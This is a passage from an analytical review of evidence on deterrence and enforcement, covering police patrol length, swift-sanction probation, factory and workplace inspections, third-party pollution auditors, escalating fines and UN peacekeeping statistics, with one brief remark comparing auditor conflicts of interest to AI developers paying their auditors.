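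*Just Enough Police Presence* (Koper, 1995) used observations from Minneapolis to compare how soon trouble returned after police visits of different lengths. Visits had to last about ten minutes to delay disorder significantly longer than a drive-through did. The best length was 11 to 15 minutes, after which extra time brought diminishing returns. According to National Policing Institute (2015) guidance, the chance of crime or disorder within half an hour was 15 percent after a drive-through and 4 percent after a stop of 10 to 16 minutes. These figures are correlations and may not reflect the effect of visit length alone, since officers may have left early for urgent calls or stayed longer at quiet times.

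Williams and Coupe tested visit length at seven hot spots in Birmingham, England. They randomly assigned each of 100 days to either three 15-minute visits or nine five-minute visits. In practice, officers averaged 2.5 visits of just under ten minutes on the long-visit days and five visits of about five minutes on the others, so total patrol time was nearly the same. Williams and Coupe conclude that crime and antisocial behaviour were about 20 percent lower on the days with longer visits, but their abstract gives the higher of the two daily averages for those days, which contradicts the conclusion unless the figures have been swapped.

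The best length for a police visit is still unsettled. *Short infrequent police stops maximize crime-free time at street segments* (2025) challenges the consensus that visits should last about 15 minutes. In its data from Antwerp, visits of 6 to 15 minutes once a day preceded the longest periods without crime. That study was observational too, and police may visit most often where they already expect trouble.

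### Swift punishment on probation

Probation lets researchers change what happens after someone is caught, whereas patrol trials mostly change the chance of being caught. In Hawaii, as in much of the United States, probation officers often let missed appointments and failed drug tests accumulate, until a judge revoked probation and imposed a long prison term. A Honolulu judge, Steven Alm, started a programme called HOPE in 2004 to end this pattern. Participants received a clear warning, took frequent random drug tests, and went to jail at once, usually for a few days, whenever they broke a rule.

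Hawken and Kleiman reported a randomised trial of HOPE in 2009, with 493 probationers. After a year, police had arrested 21 percent of the HOPE group for a new crime, compared with 47 percent of those on ordinary probation. HOPE participants also failed far fewer drug tests. Kleiman's theory predicted this outcome.

The result did not hold up well elsewhere. In 2016 Lattimore and colleagues published a trial with more than 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. HOPE did not significantly reduce arrests overall compared with ordinary probation. The evaluators judged that the four sites had carried out the programme faithfully, and they doubted that it would do better than ordinary supervision for broad groups of probationers.

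Supporters replied that a faithful copy of the procedures could still lack what had made HOPE work in Honolulu, including Alm's personal commitment and his relationship with the people he supervised. They also argued that HOPE had less to add if ordinary probation in the comparison groups at the new sites already involved closer supervision and quicker responses than in Honolulu. The second explanation is plausible, and would mean that follow-through has its largest effect where officials had previously left most violations unpunished. But supporters offered it after seeing the trial's disappointing results, so it needs its own test, and the larger trial is the better guide to what another court should expect.

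A trial on unpaid court fines is more encouraging about follow-through. Nagin describes how Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski randomly assigned offenders to different ways of making them pay. The imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive. One reason the two sets of results differ may be that paying a fine is a single act that most people can perform if they have the money, whereas staying off drugs for a year is much harder.

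### Why certainty deters more than severity

Nagin refines the finding that certainty deters more than severity, arguing that nearly all the evidence for certainty concerns the chance of being caught, not the later steps that lead to a penalty.

The evidence on severity comes mainly from careful comparisons. In California, offenders with two convictions that counted towards the state's "three strikes" law faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 percent lower than that of similar offenders with one such conviction, but achieving this reduction probably cost far more than it was worth. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect. Young people in Florida did not commit noticeably fewer crimes when they turned 18 and began to face heavier punishment in adult courts.

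Nagin infers that making punishment more severe has diminishing returns. Raising a sentence from no jail to a few days can deter, as the fines trial suggests, but raising it from 10 years to 15 adds little. Being caught still has to lead to something unpleasant, though exposure alone may be enough if the violator loses money or reputation.

Nagin and colleagues also distinguish two police roles. Police act as sentinels when they stand where a crime might happen and make it unlikely to succeed, and as apprehenders when they look for the culprit afterwards. The evidence for deterrence is much stronger for sentinels. In the studies Nagin and colleagues cite, responding faster to calls did not improve the chance of an arrest, probably because most people call long after the offender has left.

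This distinction makes arrest figures a poor measure of success. Police could deter more crimes and still solve a smaller share of those that occur, if the deterred crimes were the ones they would most easily have solved.

### Obeying without being watched

Tyler accepts that deterrence works but considers its effects weak and expensive. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 percent of the variation in drug use. He argues that people obey mainly when they see an authority as legitimate, meaning entitled to make the rule. They judge this largely by whether officials listen to them, apply rules consistently, explain decisions and treat people with respect. On this account, people who accept a rule keep following it when no one is watching, unlike those who obey only because they are watched.

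Much of Tyler's comparison of the two motives rests on surveys of people's attitudes and behaviour, but law-abiding people may respect the police because they have never had trouble with them. Random assignment would help address this problem. Tyler cites a 2022 hot spots trial in which officers trained in fair treatment patrolled intensively and crime fell, and takes it as evidence that force and fairness can be combined. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (2024), a review of 56 studies, fits that view. Programmes that worked with residents and changed conditions at hot spots had the largest effects, while aggressive order maintenance did not significantly reduce crime.

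Tyler also warns that penalties can weaken the motives he values, because people may start to treat a fine as the price of doing something they used to think was wrong. An enforcer that relies on small, certain sanctions, as HOPE did, runs this risk.

### From street offenders to firms

When German forces arrested the entire Danish police during the Second World War, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply but crimes like fraud were less affected, according to an account that Nagin and colleagues cite. Most violations by firms resemble fraud in that a patrol cannot see them. A uniformed inspector at the factory gate cannot spot a false entry in the accounts, so an inspectorate needs access to records and samples to create the risk of detection that a patrol creates on the street.

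Concentrating enforcement should transfer more easily. If a few plants cause most of the pollution, an agency can visit those plants often and the rest rarely, much as police in Minneapolis did with addresses. Unpredictable timing matters at least as much as it did in Rajasthan, since a company can pay someone to work out the inspector's schedule. Bogotá also suggests a danger that, because profit is a lasting motive, a firm under close inspection may move the violation to a subsidiary or supplier that nobody inspects.

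Probation is a poorer guide to deterring firms. Many people in the HOPE trials were struggling with addiction, while a large firm has lawyers and managers who can weigh a penalty before risking it. That may make firms easier to deter, but they can also budget for a small fine. A brief, automatic licence suspension would be closer to HOPE's few days in jail, because it would interrupt the business.

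## Trials and natural experiments on inspecting firms

Gujarat, a state in western India, has strict pollution limits and some of the country's most polluted rivers. Its regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, can order a plant to close and have its water and electricity cut off. In August 2009 a team of economists began a trial with the board to test whether more inspections would make plants cleaner. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the trial doubled the inspection rate for 480 plants and left another 480 to the board's usual practice. A random draw assigned the extra visits, whereas the board normally picks its own targets. The board became twice as likely to cite the plants with extra inspections for violations but no more likely to penalise them, and these plants improved their compliance only slightly.

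The board did punish plants, so this was not a test of inspection without punishment. In the year before the trial, it issued seven or eight closure orders for every 100 plants in the sample, according to a supplement by Duflo and colleagues. One plant did nothing after an inspection in September 2008. The board ordered it to close the following January, and 16 days later the plant installed pollution-control equipment. Inspectors returned twice, the board issued a second closure order in May, and within eight days the plant had changed its production process. The board lifted the order in June.

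Duflo and colleagues therefore reject a lack of sanctions as the explanation. They argue that the extra visits went to the wrong plants:

1. Before the trial, the board concentrated on the plants it thought were dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while the worst could expect ten.
2. The random visits went mostly to plants that the board had less reason to suspect. Inspectors found plenty of violations there, but fewer extreme ones.
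3. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which visits belonged to the trial, and they treated all the reports alike. They reserved closure mainly for extreme violators and sent the others letters.
4. Citations therefore rose while closures did not, and a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on getting under it.

The trial therefore raised the chance of detection, but mostly for violations that seldom led to a penalty.

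Even extreme violators often escaped punishment in the short run. The supplement divides each case into rounds, in which the board and the plant take turns to act. The board took no further action in about 80 percent of rounds after a reading up to twice the legal limit, and in about 70 percent after a reading more than five times the limit. A case can run to a dozen rounds, so a persistent polluter's eventual risk of punishment was higher than these figures suggest.

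Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection chosen by the board reduces pollution three times as much as one added at random. If so, doubling the number of inspections by adding random ones would increase the total reduction in pollution by only about a third. The estimate comes from a model fitted to the trial's data, so it is less certain than the trial's direct results. The model also suggests the board had poor information about which plants were polluting heavily, and better monitoring would reduce emissions.

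### Safety inspections in the United States

Random inspections had better results in California, where the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection from 1996 to 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. In testimony to Congress on the study, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. The reduction lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

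Levine and his colleagues took their injury figures from insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller safety logs, which can make injuries appear to rise after an inspection. Their comparison group was a weaker part of the study because they knew which firms the agency had selected at random, but not the full list it had selected from. They instead matched each selected firm with an uninspected firm of similar size in the same industry and region. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's review treats the study as non-experimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate.

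A later study of the federal safety agency, OSHA, used a proper lottery covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates from 2001 to 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, reports that being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over four years. For workplaces that inspectors visited, the estimate was 4 percent. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the foundation calls it "highly suggestive".

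Johnson, Levine and Toffel's own estimate, published in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), is larger, at 9 percent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. Part of the gap may arise because OSHA later inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that had not been chosen. Those inspections shrink the difference between the groups, and the lower figure isn't corrected for them. The federal evidence thus supports a real but fairly small effect, and 9 percent is probably toward the upper end of the plausible range.

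Random visits did more in the United States than in Gujarat, perhaps partly because the California study compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, while the Gujarat trial compared more inspection with less. Plants in Gujarat already received an average of 1.2 visits a year, and a first inspection may teach a firm more than a second. Levine noted that firms may have improved because inspectors gave them information or made them think about safety. Firms also save money on insurance claims and lost production when they prevent injuries, whereas a factory that cleans its waste water pays the full cost and people downstream get most of the benefit.

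These explanations are plausible but untested. The California study doesn't separate the effect of the visit from the effect of any penalty that followed, so it can't show that inspectors without the power to fine would have done as well.

OSHA could also choose its targets better. *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reports that OSHA has jurisdiction over about 8 million workplaces and, together with state agencies, can visit less than 1 percent of them. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting those workplaces. Visiting the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. This agrees with the estimate from Gujarat that choosing the right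 plants can matter more than adding visits.

### When the polluter pays the auditor

Gujarat also relied on private auditors. From 1996 the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor, who would visit three times a year and send pollution readings to the board. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

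Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 plants, all of which were also in the inspection trial. For about half of them, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
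- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their reports matched these back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the limit in 29 percent of audits. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, perhaps because a suspiciously clean plant would also attract attention. The new rules cut false reports by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of audits. Auditors who worked in both groups during the same period reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the drop was not due to better auditors working at the treated plants.

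In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution at the treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction, which fits the board's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. These plants had relied on false reports to hide from a regulator willing to close them.

Here better information made an existing threat more credible, without any new penalties for the plants. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that tying pay to accuracy helped in the second year. Copying only the cheapest part, such as rotating auditors, would be risky, because the old scheme already limited how long an auditor could stay and still produced false reports. The board later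 issued new guidelines based on the findings, according to the International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?* The same conflict of interest can arise when AI developers choose and pay their auditors.

### Fines that other firms notice

An inspection or a fine may also change the behaviour of firms that receive neither. Levine and colleagues could not measure this because they compared inspected firms with uninspected ones, so any improvement shared by both groups would not appear in their results.

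*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005), a study of water pollution in the United States, found that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the fined plant. In a state with 50 plants, a study that followed only the fined plant would therefore miss nearly all of the benefit. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

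Shimshack and Ward attribute the result to the regulator's reputation. Plant managers don't know exactly how strict the agency is, so they judge it by how it treats other plants. In theory, a fine could have the opposite effect on neighbouring plants if the agency were so small that they expected the case to keep its staff busy. The size of the measured effect suggests that plants mostly took a fine as a sign of toughness.

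The study was not a trial, and regulators do not fine at random. If they tend to issue fines after unusually bad years, violations might have fallen afterwards without them. Levine pointed out in his testimony that workplace injuries often fall back after a sudden rise. The same effect could explain some of the two-thirds reduction, but an episode he described also suggests that firms watch each other's penalties. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for keeping poor injury records. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, which Levine attributed to a change in record-keeping.

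Publicity can strengthen this effect. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a set amount. In his 2020 paper *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson, who had worked on both OSHA studies, compared what happened after penalties just above and just below that amount. The penalties were similar, so the main difference was the press release. He found that publicising one workplace's violations led others to improve their compliance and have fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

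An agency still needs inspectors to use publicity this way, because OSHA could publicise a serious violation only after an inspector had found it and the agency had penalised it. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers, so publicity may deter less where workers have little bargaining power or customers don't care about violations.

### Escalating against repeat violators

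Under the US Clean Air Act, plants with serious or repeated violations can become "high priority violators", which exposes them to closer scrutiny and larger fines. This resembles Harrington's model of a lenient and a strict group. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, fitted a model to data on plants' investments, violations and fines to estimate the effect of this practice. They estimated that if regulators stopped treating repeat violators more harshly but collected the same total in fines, damage from pollution would rise by 164 percent. To keep damage constant without the harsher treatment, regulators would have to raise fines by 519 percent.

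Blundell and colleagues explain the logic with a two-period example. A simpler version shows why the order of penalties matters. Suppose a plant's filter fails and repairing it costs $150,000. An inspector finds a violation this year and will find another next year unless the plant fixes the filter.

| Fine this year | Fine next year | Does the plant repair? | Fines paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | No | $100,000 |
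| $160,000 | $160,000 | Yes, after the first fine | $160,000 |
| None | $160,000 | Yes, after a warning | None |

Once a violation has happened, the plant owes this year's fine whether or not it makes the repair, so only next year's fine gives it a reason to act. The escalating schedule therefore gets the same repair as the heavy flat fine without charging a plant for what may have been an accident. It also costs the regulator less, since contested fines take time and legal work. The flat fine has one advantage that the example leaves out, because it gives plants a reason to maintain their filters before anything fails.

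The estimates of 164 and 519 percent come from simulations of a policy that nobody has tried, and they depend on the model being right about how plants weigh future penalties. The real gains could be smaller if companies, like the students in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, respond less sharply than theory predicts.

### Threatening an audit

Threats can work before anyone acts on them, but only if they are specific. Near the end of the Gujarat inspection trial, the researchers sent some plants a letter reminding them that they had to meet emissions limits. It had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. The plants already knew the rules, and the letter contained no new information about the chance of being caught.

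Kleven and colleagues sent more pointed letters in an experiment with about 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark, reported in 2011. The letters told one group that the tax authority would certainly audit them and another that it would audit half of them. A third group received no letter. Both the threats and an audit in the previous year increased the income that people declared themselves, but had little effect on wages and other income that employers or banks had already reported to the authority. People hid very little of that income anyway, because computers would have caught them.

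The experiment covered individuals, some of them self-employed, so its results may not carry over to large companies. But it shows that enforcement adds little where reliable information already leaves cheating with almost no chance of success. Third-party reports made it hard to misstate wages in Denmark, as honest audits began to do for pollution in Gujarat. This works only if the third party is independent of the person or firm it reports on.

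### When a penalty backfires

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, is the best-known evidence that a penalty can increase the behaviour it is meant to stop. After four weeks of observation, six of the ten centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Over the next few weeks, lateness rose to about twice its earlier level, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

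One explanation, in line with Tyler's warning about fines, is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but now saw the extra time as something they had paid for. Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation more closely related to credibility. Before the fine, parents did not know how the centre would react if they were often late, and might have feared losing their place. They then learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge. On this view, a token penalty can deter less than no penalty, because it replaces an uncertain threat with one that is certain but mild.

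The study covered only ten centres and tested one small fine, so it doesn't show whether a large fine, or one that grew with each late arrival, would have worked. The results on water pollution suggest that firms do respond to fines, at least when a fine signals that more may follow. A fine is most likely to become a price when it is small and fixed and no harsher penalty follows.

### Persuasion first, with penalties in reserve

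In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator should usually begin with persuasion. They pictured its options as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, inspectors explain the rule and ask the firm to fix the problem. If the firm refuses, the regulator moves up to warning letters, then civil fines, criminal charges, suspending the firm's licence and finally revoking it. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

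Ayres and Braithwaite had two main reasons for not starting with punishment. Many managers want to obey the law, and treating them as criminals can destroy that goodwill and lead to years of legal resistance. Punishment is also expensive, so an agency that uses it on everyone will have too little left for the firms that need it. But they thought persuasion worked best when everyone knew the regulator could, in the end, put the firm out of business.

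Gujarat's board had such a pyramid on paper, from a polite letter through citations and a 15-day closure notice to disconnection from water and power. After a plant had installed equipment, the board was about 25 percentage points more likely to take no further action against the plant at the next step. That gave plants a reason to comply, and is the kind of assurance Schelling thought a compellent threat needed. But the board was also 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to drop a case after only issuing a warning. Some of those plants may have fixed the problem without telling anyone, but if many had not fixed it, firms would learn that they could safely ignore a warning.

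Evidence for purely cooperative programmes is often poor because of selection. Members of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise employers with good safety systems, have far fewer injuries than their industry averages. As Levine told Congress, this is weak evidence that the programmes work, because a firm must have a below-average injury rate to join and stay in. If 100 average firms applied and the programme did nothing, some would still have fewer injuries two years later by luck. Those firms would become members, and the programme would appear to have made them safer.

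Cooperation and penalties support each other when firms can comply at reasonable cost, the regulator can tell who has complied, and those who refuse face steadily worse consequences. A warning then helps honest managers comply and credibly threatens dishonest ones. A regulator without good information will forgive cheats and harass honest firms. Firms can also easily ignore its advice if penalties don't escalate. Blundell and colleagues' results support escalation, but their study did not test whether a regulator should start with persuasion. The California results are consistent with inspectors helping firms by giving them information, but they could also reflect fear of a fine.

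### What happens if enforcement is cut

None of these studies followed an inspectorate as it lost staff, so their implications for cuts are indirect. Blundell and colleagues' simulation suggests that if an agency kept its inspectors and total fines but stopped escalating, pollution damage would more than double. Shimshack and Ward measured the effect of a fine over the following year, so an agency that stops fining may not be able to rely on its reputation for much longer than that. Safety improvements in California, however, lasted at least five years, perhaps because a guard on a machine or a new routine stays in place after the inspector leaves. A government that cut inspections might therefore see little change in injuries at first and wrongly conclude that the inspectors were unnecessary.

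## Statistical studies of United Nations peacekeeping

Researchers compare months and places in which the United Nations had many peacekeepers with those in which it had few. Factory inspections can be assigned at random, but nobody would allow that for sending peacekeepers to wars.

Many studies recorded only whether a mission was present. Chae's *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*, an essay in a student journal, explains that this hides large differences in mission size. The UN had 30,000 troops in Somalia in late 1993, and its police in Mozambique grew from 200 to 1,000 within ten months in 1994. Studies that record only presence count both missions the same as a handful of observers, so they can't show whether a large presence deters better than a token one.

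Newer datasets record how many troops, police and observers each mission has every month. Troops are armed and can stand between the two sides, police patrol behind the front lines, and unarmed observers watch the fighters and report what they do. Researchers compare these counts with battle deaths and with deliberate killings of civilians, which exclude deaths in crossfire.

### More troops, fewer deaths

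*United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, 2013) used monthly data on African conflicts from 1991 to 2008 and found that the warring sides killed fewer civilians when the UN committed more troops and police. On average, deployments of several thousand troops and several hundred police were associated with a dramatic fall in killings. However, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Do UN Peacekeepers Stop Atrocities* notes that larger numbers of observers were associated with more killings.

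A year later, Hultman and colleagues, in *Beyond Keeping Peace*, extended the work to battle deaths in African civil wars from 1992 to 2011. Larger numbers of armed troops were again associated with fewer deaths, but larger numbers of police and observers were not. The result for police makes sense because they patrol behind the lines, where they can protect a village but cannot separate two armies.

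Of these statistics, the observer result comes closest to testing token presence. Hultman and colleagues offer two explanations, which Chae summarises. Fighters may take the arrival of unarmed observers as a sign that the UN lacks the resolve to do more. They may also expect stronger forces to follow and rush to improve their position first. The second explanation suggests that a token force can do harm by signalling that a stronger one is coming.

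Two other explanations would make observers look worse than they are. The UN may send observers to wars where governments cannot agree on anything stronger, and those wars may be getting worse anyway. Observers also document killings that might otherwise go unrecorded, so recorded deaths could rise even if actual deaths did not. Troops differ from observers in both weapons and authority, so the comparison can't show whether weapons or authority matters more.

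### Why governments are harder to deter than rebels

If killings fall in one region of a country while the peacekeepers are all stationed in another, the drop in the national total may have nothing to do with them. *Deploying to Protect* (2019) makes this criticism of national statistics and argues that a fall in violence where peacekeepers were stationed would be stronger evidence.

In *Protection Through Presence* (2019), Fjelde, Hultman and Nilsson divided African conflict zones into squares about 55 kilometres wide and followed each one month by month. Where more peacekeepers were present, rebels attacked civilians less. Peacekeepers did much less to prevent attacks by government forces.

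The main reason is probably that a UN mission normally operates with the consent of the host government, which can keep peacekeepers out of particular areas. The mission also depends on the government for knowledge of local languages, customs and geography. If its commanders confront the army over a massacre, they risk losing the cooperation they need for the rest of their work. The auditors in Gujarat were in a similar position, because the polluting plants chose and paid them.

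Rebels have less control over a mission than the government does. They cannot order it to leave the country, and they may have to fight peacekeepers or hand over their weapons. Fjelde and her colleagues suggest that international shaming, which harms a national government politically, may work better than local patrols against violence by government forces. They infer this from where patrols failed and did not test shaming itself.

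Kim, Chae and Sandler (2025), in *Do non-UN peacekeeping operations work in conjunction with UN peacekeeping troops*, found that UN troops were more effective against government violence when other organisations had missions alongside them. One possible reason is that a government has more to lose by obstructing several organisations at once.

Kathman and Wood (2016) found that larger troop deployments reduced violence against civilians after wars ended. UN police reduced violence by former rebels but not by militias. According to Chae, militias saw the police as a threat to their illegal business, and some responded with more violence. As in Bogotá, people with a lasting profit motive were harder to deter.

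### Did the peacekeepers cause the decline?

The UN does not choose its missions at random, so selection can bias these results in either direction. For example, the foreign policy magazine Inkstick suggests that governments may invite peacekeepers in when they already expect violence to fall.

The political scientist Matthew Kocher reanalysed the 2013 data in a 2014 working paper and found "little evidence" that peacekeeping had affected violence against civilians. He observed that killings usually started to fall before the peacekeepers arrived. Comparing averages before and after can then make a mission look successful even if killings fall no faster once it arrives. For example, if killings fall by 20 every month, from 100 in January to 20 in May, and a mission arrives at the start of April, the average is 80 a month before the mission and 30 a month after it.

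Kocher suggested that fighters may have held back because they expected peacekeepers to come. Chae replied that Hultman and colleagues had already controlled for when the Security Council approved each mission, and that their results did not change. This is a good answer to the claim that the vote itself caused the decline, but it is less convincing if peace talks led to both the decline and the vote, because the killings would then have started to fall before the Council acted.

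*The Promise of Peacekeeping* (2020), by Carnegie and Mikulaschek, relies on the way African countries take turns in some of the temporary seats on the Security Council. A country holding a seat has more power to direct peacekeepers to the wars it cares about. The rotation has little to do with how violent any particular war is that month, so it works somewhat like a lottery that gives some wars extra peacekeepers.

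The calculation divides the drop in civilian deaths by the increase in peacekeepers. For example, if a war gets 1,000 more peacekeepers when a sympathetic country joins the Council, and rebels then kill 30 fewer civilians a month, every 100 extra peacekeepers prevent three deaths a month, assuming they explain the whole change. Carnegie and Mikulaschek estimated that every 100 extra peacekeepers prevented about 12 casualties a month, according to Inkstick. Almost all of the reduction was in violence by rebels, which agrees with the local data.

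That figure should not be extrapolated very far. It implies that another 1,000 peacekeepers would prevent 120 casualties a month, more than the rebels in a small war inflict in total. The method also assumes that a seat on the Council affects the war only through peacekeepers. A country with a seat could also press for sanctions or mediation, and the estimate would then attribute some of their effect to peacekeepers.

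Several studies found that peacekeeping had no benefit or did harm. Smidt's *Peacekeeping Without Helmets*, a draft whose results may change, cites studies of Bosnia and Mali in which peacekeepers had no effect on attacks against civilians. In Bosnia, the UN had a limited number of troops, and their mandates let them do little more than observe. Smidt also cites studies in which killings rose because the mission supported a government's campaign against rebels, who made up for defeats in battle by attacking civilians.

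A single war rarely shows whether peacekeeping works. Killings continued in South Sudan despite a large UN mission there, but the violence might have been even worse without it, as Hultman, Kathman and Shannon point out in *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*. Evidence from many wars suggests that larger forces protect civilians better from rebels. Kocher's objection makes the size of the effect uncertain, but it applies less to Carnegie and Mikulaschek's result, because the rotation of Council seats does not depend on whether a war is already winding down.

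### Better troops and stronger mandates

Haass and Ansorg (2018), in *Better peacekeepers, better protection*, tested whether the quality of a mission's troops matters separately from their number. Two missions of 5,000 soldiers can differ greatly if, for example, only one has working helicopters. They estimated each mission's average quality using the contributing countries' annual military spending per member of their armed forces. A mission drawn equally from one country that spends $100,000 per soldier and another that spends $10,000 would score $55,000.

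In 70 periods of conflict in Africa and Asia between 1991 and 2010, fewer civilians were killed where peacekeeping missions had better troops. Haass and Ansorg argue that well-equipped troops are more dangerous to attackers, reach remote areas and notice more of what armed groups are doing. In South Sudan, for example, which is about the size of France, the UN had over 12,000 peacekeepers, but they couldn't reach a rebel stronghold in the north-east where a government offensive had driven thousands of people from their homes.

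Military spending is a rough measure of troop quality. A rich country may send its worst-trained unit, or may join only missions that look safe. It may also put diplomatic pressure on the warring sides, in which case some of the apparent effect of its troops would come from diplomacy. Haass and Ansorg repeated the analysis on matched conflicts and on conflicts that all had peacekeepers, and got similar results. These checks reduce the concern about safe missions, but they don't separate the effect of equipment from that of diplomacy, which Haass and Ansorg treat as part of troop quality.

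Haass and Ansorg's main illustration is less persuasive than their statistics. They contrast the Central African Republic, where more than 9,000 troops failed to prevent the killing of 75 civilians in September 2015, with Mali, where about 5,000 better-equipped troops helped stabilise the country in 2013. But France had sent its own forces to both countries, and the two wars differed in many other ways. Haass and Ansorg also left Rwanda out of the analysis because the death toll of the 1994 genocide was so extreme. This is a normal statistical precaution, but it removes the worst failure of a small UN force from the evidence.

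Authority is harder to measure than troop numbers or spending because most of a mission's powers stay the same from month to month, and the Security Council tends to change them when a war changes. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a useful case because the UN mission there began offensive operations against armed groups in 2013. The working paper *In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng, 2025) found that these operations significantly reduced deaths in fighting between armed sides but did little to protect civilians.

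This result fits the idea that authority deters only the acts an enforcer uses it against. In the new operations, troops attacked armed groups, and troops attacking a rebel base cannot also guard a village. The result comes from only one case, and the mission received new combat troops along with its new powers, so the reduction in deaths cannot show what the powers would have achieved alone.

### Persuasion and civilian staff

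The finding that more troops mean fewer deaths is puzzling because OIOS found that peacekeepers almost never use force to protect civilians.

In her 2019 book *Power in Peacekeeping*, the political scientist Lise Howard argued that missions work mainly by persuasion and inducement rather than force. Missions persuade by mediating disputes, and the inducements are benefits such as aid or jobs that the parties would lose by returning to war. She had already criticised the move towards combat. In *The Kigali Principles on the Protection of Civilians*, Howard (2016) wrote that peacekeeping's founders took its basic rules from the non-violent civil rights and anti-colonial movements. Those rules are impartiality, the consent of the warring sides and the use of force only in self-defence.

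Several results fit her argument. *Does peacekeeping by civilians work* found that rebels killed fewer members of government forces when the UN spent more on the civilian part of its missions. In Smidt's draft, areas with more civilian staff had fewer rebel atrocities between 2000 and 2011. *Computational and Robustness Reproducibility of UN Peacekeeping and Democratization in Conflict-Affected Countries* replicated the findings of a study that had linked peacekeeping with democracy after a war, more strongly for civilian than for uniformed staff.

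Missions' rare use of force is not strong evidence for Howard's argument. Soldiers who deter an attack don't have to fire, so a mission that works by deterrence would also rarely use force. The observers are also a problem for her argument, because they are unarmed and were associated with more killings. A defender could reply that observers mostly write reports, while civilian staff settle disputes and organise elections, so the work people do matters more than whether they are armed.

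The troop statistics may provide the strongest argument for Howard. Large military missions usually bring more aid, jobs and mediators, so troop numbers partly measure those too. If a study finds fewer deaths where there are more troops, inducements could therefore be the cause. Smidt tried to separate the effects of troops and civilians by counting civilian and military staff in each area, and found that neither seemed to strengthen the effect of the other. But civilians tended to work where troops had already arrived, so these results don't show that civilians could have worked there without troops.

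The same limit applies to unarmed civilian protection, in which groups such as Nonviolent Peaceforce accompany threatened people without weapons or military backing. An unarmed UN official in a town with a UN battalion resembles the community support officers in Peterborough, who could call a constable by radio. An aid worker in a town without soldiers has no such backup, so the results for UN staff are weak evidence of how well that worker can protect others.

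The main datasets record numbers of personnel and spending, but not what peacekeepers do when someone attacks a village, so they provide almost no direct evidence on follow-through. Two missions with the same troop numbers and spending would look identical even if one always responded and the other never left its base. The average effect of troops therefore combines both kinds of mission, and it may understate what a force that reliably responded could achieve.

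### When missions leave

Peacekeeping can look like a failure in its first years. Africa Portal's *Do peacekeepers bring peace?* reports that across ten large African missions since 2000, average deaths rose after deployment and fell only after about three years. This is a simple average with no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the missions caused the rise. The UN tends to intervene when a war is getting worse, and Zeng notes that a mission often takes about six months to reach full strength after the Security Council approves it. A government that judged a mission after 18 months could close it before the situation improved.

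Zeng's paper is one of the few attempts to measure what happens after peacekeepers leave. It divides Africa into squares like those in the 2019 local study and follows them from 1994 to 2020, comparing changes in violence in places that received peacekeepers with changes elsewhere. Conflict was less likely where peacekeepers were present, and deaths fell in the short term. But deaths rose again in the long run, after the missions had withdrawn in stages.

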